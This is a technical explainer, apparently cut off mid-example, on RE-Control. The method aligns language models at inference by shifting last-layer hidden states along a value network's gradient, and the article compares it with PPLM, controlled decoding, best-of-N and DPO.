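# Steering language models at test time by editing hidden states with a learned value function

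## Background: rewards, values and hidden states in text generation

Developers usually steer a language model by rewriting its prompt or retraining its weights. Hidden-state control instead changes the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A small separate network uses these numbers partway through to predict how good the finished answer will be, and at each step a controller shifts them slightly to raise that prediction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as RE-Control. Other groups have since revised it and compared it with simpler alternatives.

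### How a language model produces a token

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The models at issue are transformers, which pass a vector (a list of numbers) through a stack of layers, each of which transforms it. These intermediate vectors are the hidden states, or activations. Call the vector that leaves the last layer $o_t$. The model multiplies it by a fixed output matrix $W$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, and the model draws the next token at random from the result:

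$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}(W o_t)$$

The model then takes the new token as input and repeats the cycle until it samples an end-of-sequence token. Strictly, logits are the scores that $W$ outputs, but Kong and colleagues use the word for $o_t$, the vector that $W$ takes as input.

Each token also depends on the ones before it. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, the model compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much of each value to use. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) explains that the software stores and reuses these vectors to avoid recomputing them at every step. In discussing which pairs a system can safely delete, *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that a stored pair can contribute to every later step. An edit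 to a stored pair can therefore affect the rest of the answer, whereas an edit to $o_t$ directly affects only one token. The stored "values" are unrelated to the value functions described below.

### Reward models and value functions

Steering needs a target, and the usual one is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, scores both answers, and the training procedure treats the gap between the scores as a prediction about which answer people chose:

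$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. If two responses' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the collected pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. A reward of 6 therefore means little by itself, and scores from two reward models are not on the same scale.

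A reward model of this kind grades finished answers. Anyone who wants to intervene at the twelfth token needs a forecast instead, and that is what a value function supplies. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define it as the reward to expect if the base model, the language model being steered, carries on from the present point:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) \mid \text{the base model continues from } y_{1:t}\,\big]$$

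Suppose a base model responds to a request with an evasive answer nine times in ten, which earns a reward of 0, and with a useful answer one time in ten, which earns a reward of 2. Before the first token, the value is 0.2. Once the opening words commit the model to the useful answer, the value is 2, even though the reward model has not yet scored anything.

To train a value function, researchers sample complete answers, score them, and fit a network to the partial answers. The network can learn to predict the final reward directly, which is a noisy target but correct on average. It can also learn to match its own prediction one token later, with the true reward as the target at the end of the answer. This second method uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a partial answer equals the average value one token later.

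A value function's predictions are specific to the model that generates the text because, as Lambert points out, its training targets change when that model changes. A value function fitted to the base model's answers predicts the outcome assuming no one edits the hidden states from that point on. A controller that edits the hidden states at every token violates that assumption.

### Expected reward minus a penalty for drift

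Pushing reward as high as possible is a poor plan, because a reward model is accurate only on text somewhat like the text it learned from. The common objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the steered distribution over answers and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the original one. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the steered model favours answers to which the base model gives low probability. Another reason for the penalty, given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that without it a model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

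The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

That is, take the base model's probability for each answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward over $\lambda$, and rescale so that the total is 1. In the example above, $\lambda = 1$ lifts the useful answer from 10% to about 45%, and $\lambda = 0.5$ lifts it to about 86%. An answer that the base model would never give stays at zero whatever its reward. (Mudgal and colleagues attach their $\lambda$ to the reward instead of the penalty, so in their formulas a larger $\lambda$ means stronger steering.)

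Nobody can compute the rescaling constant $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The methods below approximate $\pi^*$, or something like it, in different ways without computing that sum.

### Five ways of pursuing the objective

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps. Lambert counts four networks in PPO: the model in training, a frozen copy for the KL term, the reward model and a learned value function. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs fewer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward as $\lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}}) + \lambda \log Z(x)$. The $Z$ terms cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the language model can be trained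 directly on preference pairs with a standard classification loss and no separate reward model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources either method needs by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. The base model generates N answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This method is crude but hard to beat. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which best-of-N comes close to the highest win rate possible at a given divergence. However, the model must generate N full answers for each prompt, and the user sees nothing until all of them are complete.

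Controlled decoding adjusts the token probabilities. Before sampling each token, the decoder scores the candidates with a value function and multiplies each one's probability by the exponential of its scaled score. Mudgal and colleagues proved that this solves a token-by-token version of the KL objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the whole-answer version. They also tried a hybrid that samples K continuations a few tokens long, keeps the one with the highest value, and continues from there. This hybrid matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Some versions of controlled decoding replace the value function with an ordinary reward model applied to unfinished text.

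Static steering adds one fixed vector to the hidden state at every token. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe a typical method, which records the model's activations when it is prompted to be honest and when it is prompted to lie, then uses the difference as a direction for honesty. The version that Kong and colleagues used as a baseline fits a linear regression from the hidden state after the prompt to the expected reward, then shifts the hidden state in the direction of the regression's weights. Static steering adds almost no computation while the model runs, but it applies the same shift whether the answer is going well or badly.

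A hidden-state controller computes a new vector, called the control signal, at each token. RE-Control finds this vector by following the gradient of a small value network for a few steps, and it limits drift by keeping the edit small instead of computing a KL divergence. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps this method but also uses pairwise preferences to train the value function.

### Plug and Play Language Models, the ancestor

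In 2019, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues had already pushed activations along a gradient during generation in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), using the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. Kong and colleagues trace activation editing back to that work. PPLM pairs the language model with an attribute model that rates text for a topic or a sentiment. The attribute model can be as simple as a word list or a single-layer classifier. At each token, PPLM computes how the rating would change with the stored keys and values, moves them three to ten steps in the direction that raises the rating, reruns the model and samples.

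Plug and Play Language Models also used a KL term to keep the edited next-token distribution near the original, and blended the two distributions before sampling. Dathathri and colleagues warned that without such measures the text drifts into improbable regions and scores well on the classifier without having the desired attribute. The same risk, called overoptimisation, applies to every method that optimises a learned score.

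Their experiments compared editing with reranking, which picks the best of several samples and is closely related to best-of-N. Human annotators judged 11.1% of plain GPT-2 samples to be on the requested topic. Reranking raised this to 15.8%, editing to 46.9%, and the two together to 51.7%. For sentiment, reranking raised the share of samples that matched the request from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly more than editing (39.6%), and the combination reached 73.7%. Editing alone also cut the sentiment samples' fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. A plausible explanation offered for the difference between topic and sentiment is that reranking can only choose among samples the base model produces. GPT-2 often produces negative sentences unprompted, so a few samples will include one, but they may include nothing on a given topic.

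PPLM did not predict how a passage would turn out. Its word lists raised the probability of topical words at the next token, and its classifier rated only the text up to that token. That may be enough for sentiment, which shows in individual words, but the opening of a harmful answer can look much like the opening of a harmless one. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) describes FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, as using a classifier that takes a partial text and predicts whether the complete text will meet the constraint. FUDGE used this prediction to reweight tokens and did not edit activations. RE-Control combines PPLM's gradient edits with a similar prediction. It also replaces the narrow attribute with a general reward, and *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) draws the same distinction between its own aim and PPLM's.

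### Datasets and measures

Two datasets recur in the experiments. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Each entry has a prompt and two answers, with a label for the one people preferred. Kong and colleagues count 161,000 training samples and 8,550 test samples. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, has the same format but takes its questions and answers from Reddit and infers preferences from users' votes. Those votes can reflect an answer's wit or good timing as well as its helpfulness.

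The experiments also share four measures, which *Pref-CTRL* still reported in 2026. Average reward is the mean score that the reward model gives to answers on the test prompts. RE-Control's value function learns from that same reward model, so a higher average shows that the controller achieved its objective, but not that the objective was a good one. Averages also can't be compared across datasets, because each dataset has its own reward model. Before any steering, Vicuna-7B scores 5.89 on HH-RLHF and −5.68 on SHP.

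Win rate is how often an outside judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Kong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the two answers from 1 to 10, in random order, using the answer that people had preferred in the dataset as the reference. Unsteered Vicuna-7B already wins 57.6% of the time on HH-RLHF, so a win rate above 50% doesn't show that steering helped. Other experiments use the base model's own answer as the reference, and Mudgal and colleagues used the reward model as the judge, which removes the independence that makes the measure useful. The samples can also be small. The HH-RLHF comparison used 300 prompts, so a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. A language model judge may also favour long answers or a certain style.

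Diversity measures how little an answer repeats itself. For runs of two, three and four tokens, one divides the number of distinct runs in the answer by the total number, then multiplies the three fractions. An answer that repeats the same phrase over and over scores near zero, while a string of random words or a very short answer scores close to 1. The score is calculated separately for each answer, so a model that gave every user the same varied paragraph would still do well.

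Coherence is the cosine similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the prompt and the answer, which a separate sentence-embedding model produces. It measures whether an answer stays on the subject, not whether it is true or follows logically. Coherence and quality as judged by GPT-4 can also move in opposite directions. When Kong and colleagues prompted Vicuna-7B to be more helpful and harmless on SHP, coherence fell from 0.657 to 0.570 while the win rate rose from 40.3% to 56.6%.

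## How RE-Control computes an edit at each token

RE-Control takes its structure from optimal control, the theory engineers use to steer robots and vehicles through a sequence of decisions. Kong and colleagues start from the standard description of a system that moves in discrete steps and is partly random:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t, \omega_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$, $u_t$ is the input a controller chooses, and $\omega_t$ is noise. Applying the theory to a language model requires deciding what each symbol stands for.

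### The language model as a system to be controlled

The state has to contain everything the model needs in order to carry on. For a transformer partway through an answer, that is the stored keys and values of all the tokens so far, written $h_t$, together with the last-layer hidden state $o_t$. The prompt sets the initial state. One step of generation is then

$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}(W o_t), \qquad (h_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f_{\text{LM}}(h_t, y_t)$$

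The function $f_{\text{LM}}$ is a deterministic forward pass that adds the new token's keys and values to the key-value cache and outputs the next last-layer hidden state. The only random step in the cycle is sampling $y_t$, so the sampled token serves as the noise $\omega_t$.

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, call $o_t$ the pre-logit and write the output layer with a bias term, which Kong and colleagues omit. An implementation should use the base model's own output layer.

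An ordinary language model has no $u_t$. Kong and colleagues add one to each half of the state:

$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}\big(W(o_t + u^o_t)\big), \qquad (h_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f_{\text{LM}}(h_t + u^h_t,\; y_t)$$

The signal $u^o_t$ affects the token about to be drawn, and it affects the rest of the answer only through that token. The signal $u^h_t$ enters the following forward pass, so it first affects the token after that one, and it stays in the store from then on. All of Kong and colleagues' experiments use $u^o_t$ alone. From here on, $u_t$ means the vector added to the last-layer hidden state.

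### The objective

The reward is zero at every step until the model draws the end-of-sequence token, and at that point it is the reward model's score for the whole answer. The score need not come from human preferences. Kong and colleagues give the example of a rule that awards 1 to a summary of fewer than ten words and 0 to anything longer. The controller should then choose its signals to solve

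$$\max_{u_1, \dots, u_T} \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert u_t \rVert_2^2$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets the price of editing. The penalty takes the place of the KL term in the usual objective, but it measures something different. The squared norm is a distance between hidden states, and it takes no account of the output matrix. Two signals of the same length can have very different effects on the token probabilities, depending on their direction.

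The squared-norm penalty coincides with a KL penalty in one setting. Kanai and colleagues' controller adds Gaussian noise to the hidden state, with mean $u_t$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The KL divergence between that noise and zero-mean noise with the same variance is $\sum_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. This identity motivates the squared norm but does not make it a KL penalty on the text, because the divergence is between distributions over noise vectors rather than answers, and RE-Control's signals contain no noise.

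### Training the value function

Training begins with the frozen base model answering each training prompt without edits. The reward model scores the finished answer, and the software stores the last-layer hidden state at every token. The formulation allows several answers per prompt, but Kong and colleagues sampled one. The dataset's own answers are not used at this stage, so human preferences affect training only through the reward model. For HH-RLHF, this was a public model built on LLaMA-7B. For SHP, it was UltraRM-13B, which the group adopted after dropping another public reward model as unreliable.

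Kanai and colleagues, whose method needs no training, object to the resources this step requires and point to the 349,000 SHP prompts it used. Storing a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at half precision takes about 8 kilobytes, so a 128-token answer takes about a megabyte, and the full SHP set would take up to roughly 370 gigabytes.

The value function $V_\phi$, a small network with weights $\phi$, then learns by regression. Its loss is a sum over all stored states:

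$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(o_t) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the answer} \\ V_\phi(o_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These are the Bellman targets introduced earlier, with the true reward entering only at the final state.

Take an answer of three tokens, the last of them the end-of-sequence token, with a final reward of 2. Suppose the network initially predicts 0 everywhere and each pass over the data moves every prediction halfway to its target:

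| Pass | Targets for the three states | Predictions after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 0.25, 1, 1.75 |
| 4 | 1, 1.75, 2 | 0.63, 1.38, 1.88 |

The reward's effect moves back one token per pass, reaching the second state on pass 2 and the first on pass 3. With enough passes, all three predictions approach 2. If the base model produced answers worth 0 as often as answers worth 2 from the same first state, some of that state's targets would approach 2 and others 0. Minimizing squared error would then bring its prediction to the average, 1, which is the correct value.

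Training must treat the target $v_t$ as a constant, which Kong and colleagues write as "stop-grad". Otherwise, the optimiser could close the gap between $V_\phi(o_2)$ and $V_\phi(o_3)$ either by raising the earlier prediction or by lowering the later one, which moves the better-informed estimate towards the less-informed one. Blocking the gradient through the target leaves only the first option.

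Real training is messier than the table. With one answer per prompt, the training data almost never contains two continuations of the same text, so the network has to average across different prompts with similar hidden states. Long answers add another difficulty. If the reward moved back one token per pass, it would need 128 passes to reach the start of a 128-token answer, and Kong and colleagues trained for 100. Shared weights loosen this limit, because an update for one state also changes the predictions for others, but the prediction at an early token still depends on a long chain of the network's own estimates. Regressing every state directly on the final reward would remove the chain, but the targets would be noisier.

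The equations also assign a reward only when the model samples the end-of-sequence token, but many answers reach the 128-token limit first. For example, one of the printed Vicuna-7B answers stops just after the number of its third item. The natural fix is to score the truncated text and treat its last token as the end.

Kanai and colleagues found that the public RE-Control code lacked a preprocessing step for HH-RLHF prompts. This step removes the dataset's answer from each entry and marks the speakers' turns, and they added it before running their comparison.

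The regression does not always work. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports training the value function on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different reward models. The value function performed well for translation but "did not train well" on HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets for which Kong and colleagues designed the method. The paper attributes the problem to the reward model paired with the value function. Anyone implementing RE-Control should check the value function's predictions on held-out answers before using its gradients.

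### What the value network takes as input

In principle, the value function needs the whole state, including the keys and values, because two contexts could produce nearly the same $o_t$, and hence nearly the same next-token probabilities, yet lead to different endings. A network that takes only $o_t$ would give both contexts nearly the same value. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that policy iteration, the procedure behind the method, strictly requires the full state, but they fed in $o_t$ alone and found that sufficient for good results. Leaving out the stored keys and values is less drastic than it sounds, since $o_t$ is computed by a stack of layers that draw on all of them.

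*Pref-CTRL*, which copies the value network's architecture, lists three linear layers. The first two each map 4,096 numbers to 4,096 and are followed by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The third maps the result to a single number. The network has about 34 million weights, or half a percent of the number in a 7-billion-parameter base model. Kong and colleagues used three layers for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF and two layers in their other experiments, always with a width of 4,096. They trained the network with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 512.

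### One round of policy iteration

In control theory, a policy is a rule that assigns a control signal to every state. The textbook way to find a good policy is policy iteration, which alternates between two steps until the policy stops changing. The evaluation step estimates the value of each state under the current policy. The improvement step uses those estimates to form a new policy that picks the signal with the highest expected reward from then on in each state.

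RE-Control performs one round of policy evaluation and policy improvement. The starting policy makes no edits ($u_t = 0$ in every state), so evaluating it means estimating the value function of the unedited base model, which the regression above does. The improvement step is the gradient ascent that runs while the model generates.

Kong and colleagues deliberately stop after one round to keep the steered model close to the original. Each further round would estimate values on the assumption that the controller keeps editing, and would build new edits on that assumption. They do not mention a practical reason for stopping, which is that a second round would require new training answers from the steered model, with the controller running at every token, and then another regression.

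The drawback is that the controller undervalues openings that it could exploit later. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 1 for certain. Another leads to a reward of 2 with probability 0.2 and to 0 otherwise, so the value function assigns it a value of 0.4. The controller steers towards the first opening. But if a later edit could raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the second opening would be worth 1.8. Only a second round of evaluation could detect this, and Kong and colleagues list extra rounds as future work.

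Even if improvement stops after one round, it never lowers the expected reward when the value function and the choice of signal are exact. This holds even though the values ignore later edits. RE-Control approximates both the value function and the choice of signal, so it lacks this guarantee.

### The loop at each token

Once the value function is trained, its weights stay fixed too, and generation runs as follows:

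1. Run the base model's forward pass to get the last-layer hidden state $o_t$.
2. Set $u = 0$.
3. Compute the gradient of $V_\phi$ at $o_t + u$ and update $u \leftarrow u + \alpha \nabla V_\phi(o_t + u)$. Do this $n$ times.
4. Sample the next token from $\text{softmax}(W(o_t + u))$.
5. Discard $u$ and return to step 1 with the new token, unless the answer has ended or reached the length limit.

Step 3 takes the gradient with respect to the value network's input, the hidden state, not the network's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the predicted reward fastest. RE-Control recomputes it at the edited hidden state after every update. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, runs only through the small value network, so the base model still makes a single forward pass per token.

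It may seem odd to maximise the value of the present state when policy improvement is about what happens next. The Bellman equation connects the two. The true value of an edited state is the average, over the tokens that the edited probabilities might yield, of the value one step later:

$$V(h_t, o_t + u) = \sum_{y} \text{softmax}\big(W(o_t+u)\big)_y \; V\big(f_{\text{LM}}(h_t, y)\big)$$

A signal raises this sum by shifting probability towards tokens with higher expected reward, as intended. This argument holds for the true value function, but the learned network was trained only on hidden states that the base model produced without edits, and $o_t + u$ is usually not one of them. The network's gradient at the edited point is therefore an extrapolation, and the training data support it less the further $u$ moves the state from $o_t$.

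As a toy case, suppose the earlier base model gives a useful answer (reward 2) one time in ten and an evasive one (reward 0) otherwise, the first token determines which answer it gives, and the hidden state is a single number. The gap between the two tokens' scores is then $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. If a control signal $u$ adds directly to that gap, the exact value function is $V(u) = 2\sigma(u - 2.2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward model's formula. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first update moves $u$ by 0.09 and raises the probability of the useful opening from 10% to about 11%. The probability reaches 30% after ten updates and 92% after thirty. The early steps are small because the value curve is nearly flat where the useful opening is improbable, and the steps grow as the curve steepens.

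### Small steps in place of a penalty

The update loop omits the $\lambda$ term in the objective. Including it would subtract $2\lambda u$ from the gradient in each update, pulling the state back towards the original more strongly as the edit grew. Kong and colleagues instead rely on a small step size and a limited number of updates to keep $u$ small, which they call implicit regularisation.

Each update moves the hidden state by $\alpha$ times the length of the gradient. After $n$ updates, the control signal is at most $\alpha n$ times as long as the largest gradient encountered, so $\alpha n$ roughly limits the signal's length.

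The correspondence is exact when the value function is linear over the region the edit crosses. With a constant gradient $g$, $n$ updates of step size $\alpha$ end at $u = \alpha n g$. The penalised objective for a single token, $g \cdot u - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$, has its maximum at $u = g/(2\lambda)$. The two agree when $\lambda = 1/(2\alpha n)$, so doubling the number of updates has the same effect as halving the penalty. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so this approximation is reasonable for short edits but poor for long ones.

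Kong and colleagues used the following settings on HH-RLHF, and the conference version adds those for SHP:

| Base model and dataset | Layers in value network | Step size $\alpha$ | Updates $n$ | $\alpha n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 3 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 2 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 2 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 2 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

Prompts could be up to 2,048 tokens long and answers up to 128 tokens in all four cases. The Vicuna-7B setting on HH-RLHF corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.03 under the linear approximation.

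The gradient depends on the scale of the reward, so the rows do not show which model received the larger edits. If a reward model's scores all doubled, the gradients of a value function fitted to them would also double, and the same $\alpha$ and $n$ would move the hidden state about twice as far. Step sizes therefore do not transfer between reward models, or here between the two datasets.

The budget is more informative when compared within a dataset. *Pref-CTRL* reran RE-Control from its official code with UltraRM as the reward model. It used 100 updates per token on both datasets, with $\alpha = 0.5$ on HH-RLHF and $\alpha = 1$ on SHP, and allowed answers of up to 256 tokens. On SHP, where the original experiments also used UltraRM, these settings give twice the original budget for Vicuna-7B. *Pref-CTRL* also trained the value function differently, for 50 epochs at a tenth of the original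 learning rate. Its RE-Control results therefore come from a somewhat different controller than the 2024 one.

Limiting the number of updates works differently from penalizing the size of the edit. With a penalty, gradient ascent settles at the point where any further gain in predicted reward is too small to justify a larger edit, and extra updates change nothing. Without one, the edit keeps changing as long as the value network's gradient is nonzero, even if the network's predictions are no longer reliable. The number of updates is then the main safeguard against excessive edits, so it has to be chosen carefully.

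### Choosing the step size and the number of updates

Kong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $n$ using 1,000 prompts set aside from the training data. They generated answers under different combinations of the two values and kept the combination with the highest sum of average reward, diversity and coherence. They did not use GPT-4's judgements to choose the values, so the GPT-4 win rate remained an independent check on the choice.

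Adding the three measures is convenient but arbitrary, because diversity and, in practice, coherence lie between 0 and 1, while the reward's scale depends on the reward model. On HH-RLHF, unsteered Vicuna-7B scores 0.816 for diversity and 0.568 for coherence, so an overlong edit that reduced both to zero would lower the sum by about 1.4. A setting that produced gibberish would still have a higher sum if it raised the average reward by more than that. If the reward model's scores were spread ten times as widely, diversity and coherence would barely affect the sum.

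The rule seems to have worked for these reward models, since the chosen settings did not noticeably reduce diversity or coherence. With another reward model, it would be better to put the three measures on comparable scales first, or to set minimum levels for diversity and coherence and maximise reward among the settings that meet them.

### The untested extension to keys and values

Kong and colleagues also sketch a version in which the value network uses the other part of the state, the stored keys and values. This store grows with every token, but the network needs an input of fixed size, so they add a small attention step. It takes the dot product of an extra vector with each stored key and uses the results as weights to sum the stored values into a single vector. The network then takes that vector together with $o_t$ as input.

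This would permit two separate changes. The value function could take the full state as input while the controller still edited only $o_t$, which would remove the theoretical objection to the present network and barely change the loop. Or the controller could also edit the keys and values, using the value function's gradient with respect to them. Kong and colleagues predict that editing them "should further improve the performance", but did not try it.

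Edits in Plug and Play Language Models, the earlier method that edited the store, affected the token about to be drawn, but in Kong and colleagues' equations an edit to the store would take effect one token later.

Edits to the store would let the controller influence the rest of the answer more directly, but they would also accumulate, making the states harder for the value function to evaluate. After fifty tokens, it would be evaluating states unlike any in its training data, which would strengthen the case for more than one round of policy iteration.

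## What theory says a last-layer edit can and cannot do

RE-Control edits only the last-layer hidden state. A single matrix multiplication turns that state into token scores, so the edit is simple enough to analyse with algebra.

### A shift of token scores

The output matrix is linear, so

$$W(o_t + u) = W o_t + W u$$

The first term holds the base model's scores, and the second adds a number to each of them. If $w_y$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to token $y$, the number for that token is $w_y \cdot u$, and the token's probability becomes

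$$p_u(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{w_y \cdot u}}{\sum_z p_0(z)\, e^{w_z \cdot u}}$$

where $p_0$ is the unedited distribution. (This assumes that the software adds $u$ directly before $W$, as in the equations of Kong and colleagues, and after any final normalisation layer.) Controlled decoding also multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of a score. A last-layer edit is therefore a kind of controlled decoding in which every score has to take the form $w_y \cdot u$.

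Kong and colleagues found that a helpful prompt improved RE-Control more than it improved controlled decoding. They suggested that editing activations might be "more flexible than merely changing the final token probability". That explanation cannot be right for the edits they tested, because those edits change only the next token's probabilities. If anything, they are less flexible. Vicuna-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and controlled decoding can give each one its own score, whereas the edit can change only 4,096 numbers. The edit's advantage is that it adjusts all 32,000 scores at once without evaluating any candidate token separately.

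The restriction is a form of the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if the hidden state has too few dimensions, there is some context in which the model cannot match the true next-token distribution. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) describes the same limit in terms of the scores, which are confined to a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state. If two tokens have similar rows in the output matrix, a controller therefore moves their scores up or down together, even if one token leads to a good answer and the other to a bad one.

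Despite this limit, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a model can still get the most likely token right, and match its probability to any precision, if its hidden state has at least two dimensions and its output matrix is suitable. A controller, however, has to use the base model's output matrix. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and three equally likely tokens have rows 1, 0 and −1 in that matrix. A positive edit favours the first token and a negative edit favours the third, but no edit can raise the middle token's probability above its original one in three. In general, an edit can make a token nearly certain only if its row is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the rows.

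A last-layer edit affects later computation only by changing which token the model draws. It can make the model begin with "I can't help" instead of "First", but it cannot change how the model interprets the prompt.

An edit at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers, which transform it nonlinearly. It also changes the keys and values that those layers store for the current position, so the rest of the answer can change even if the next token does not. A direct edit to the stored keys and values can also change the rest of the answer this way. Kong and colleagues' claim of greater flexibility would be true of either kind of edit.

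### The gradient that raises expected value

Since the edit works only through the next token, its benefit depends on what each token leads to. Let $q_y = V(f_{\text{LM}}(h_t, y))$ be the value of continuing with token $y$. By the Bellman equation, the expected value after an edit is

$$J(u) = \sum_y p_u(y)\, q_y$$

What follows is a derivation from these definitions, not a finding of Kong and colleagues. Differentiating the formula for $p_u$ gives $\nabla p_u(y) = p_u(y)(w_y - \bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average row under $p_u$. Therefore

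$$\nabla J(u) = \sum_y p_u(y)\,(w_y - \bar{w})\, q_y = \text{Cov}_{p_u}(w_y, q_y)$$

The true gradient of expected value is the covariance between a token's unembedding row and the value of continuing with that token. It points towards the rows of tokens with better continuations, weighted by how likely those tokens are.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rate of gain from a short move in any unit direction $v$ is at most the standard deviation of $w_y \cdot v$ times the standard deviation of $q_y$, both taken over the next-token distribution. If the model is almost sure of its next token, both factors are usually small and a short edit achieves little. A short edit also achieves little if all the plausible tokens lead to equally good answers. Edits matter most when several tokens are plausible and lead to answers of different quality.

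Computing this gradient exactly would require $q_y$ for every token, which takes a forward pass for each candidate. RE-Control instead follows $\nabla V_\phi(o_t + u)$. This is a different quantity, because $V_\phi$ learns how reward varies between contexts with different hidden states, not how it changes when the hidden state is edited within one context.

Suppose the hidden state partly encodes whether the user's question is easy, and the base model earns high rewards on easy questions. The value network will correctly predict a higher reward when the state looks like that of an easy question. Its gradient will push the state in that direction even when the question is hard. The edit then favours tokens that tend to begin answers to easy questions, but it doesn't make the question any easier.

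More data from the unedited model would still give no direct evidence about the effect of changing the last-layer state while holding the stored keys and values fixed, even if the network also takes the keys and values as input. The model computes both from the same tokens, so an unedited run almost never pairs the same keys and values with two different last-layer states. The effect can be calculated from $W$ and the values $q_y$, but the regression does not use $W$.

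### An example with three tokens

Take a hidden state with two coordinates, currently (0, 0), and three tokens:

| Token | Row of $W$ | Value of continuing | Probability before | Probability after $u = (0.6, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The covariance at the starting point is (1/3, 0), so one step of size 1.8 gives the edit in the last column. The expected value, which here equals the probability of A, rises from 0.33 to 0.54. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.11.

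Exact reweighting, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of its scaled value, does slightly better, reaching about 0.56 at the same KL. It raises A equally relative to B and C, whereas the edit takes more probability from C than from B.

In this small example, the output matrix allows the better distribution, and the edit (0.63, −0.31) produces it. That edit is longer than (0.6, 0) but has the same KL divergence. For small edits, the divergence is approximately half the variance of $w_y \cdot u$ under the next-token distribution, so it depends on how unevenly the edit changes the tokens' scores. A penalty on squared length can therefore favour a slightly worse edit. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates, exact reweighting will usually be impossible.

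Now add a third coordinate that $W$ ignores, so that the rows become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Suppose this coordinate was higher on easy questions in the training data, and the value network has learned

$$V_\phi(o) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\, o_1 + o_3$$

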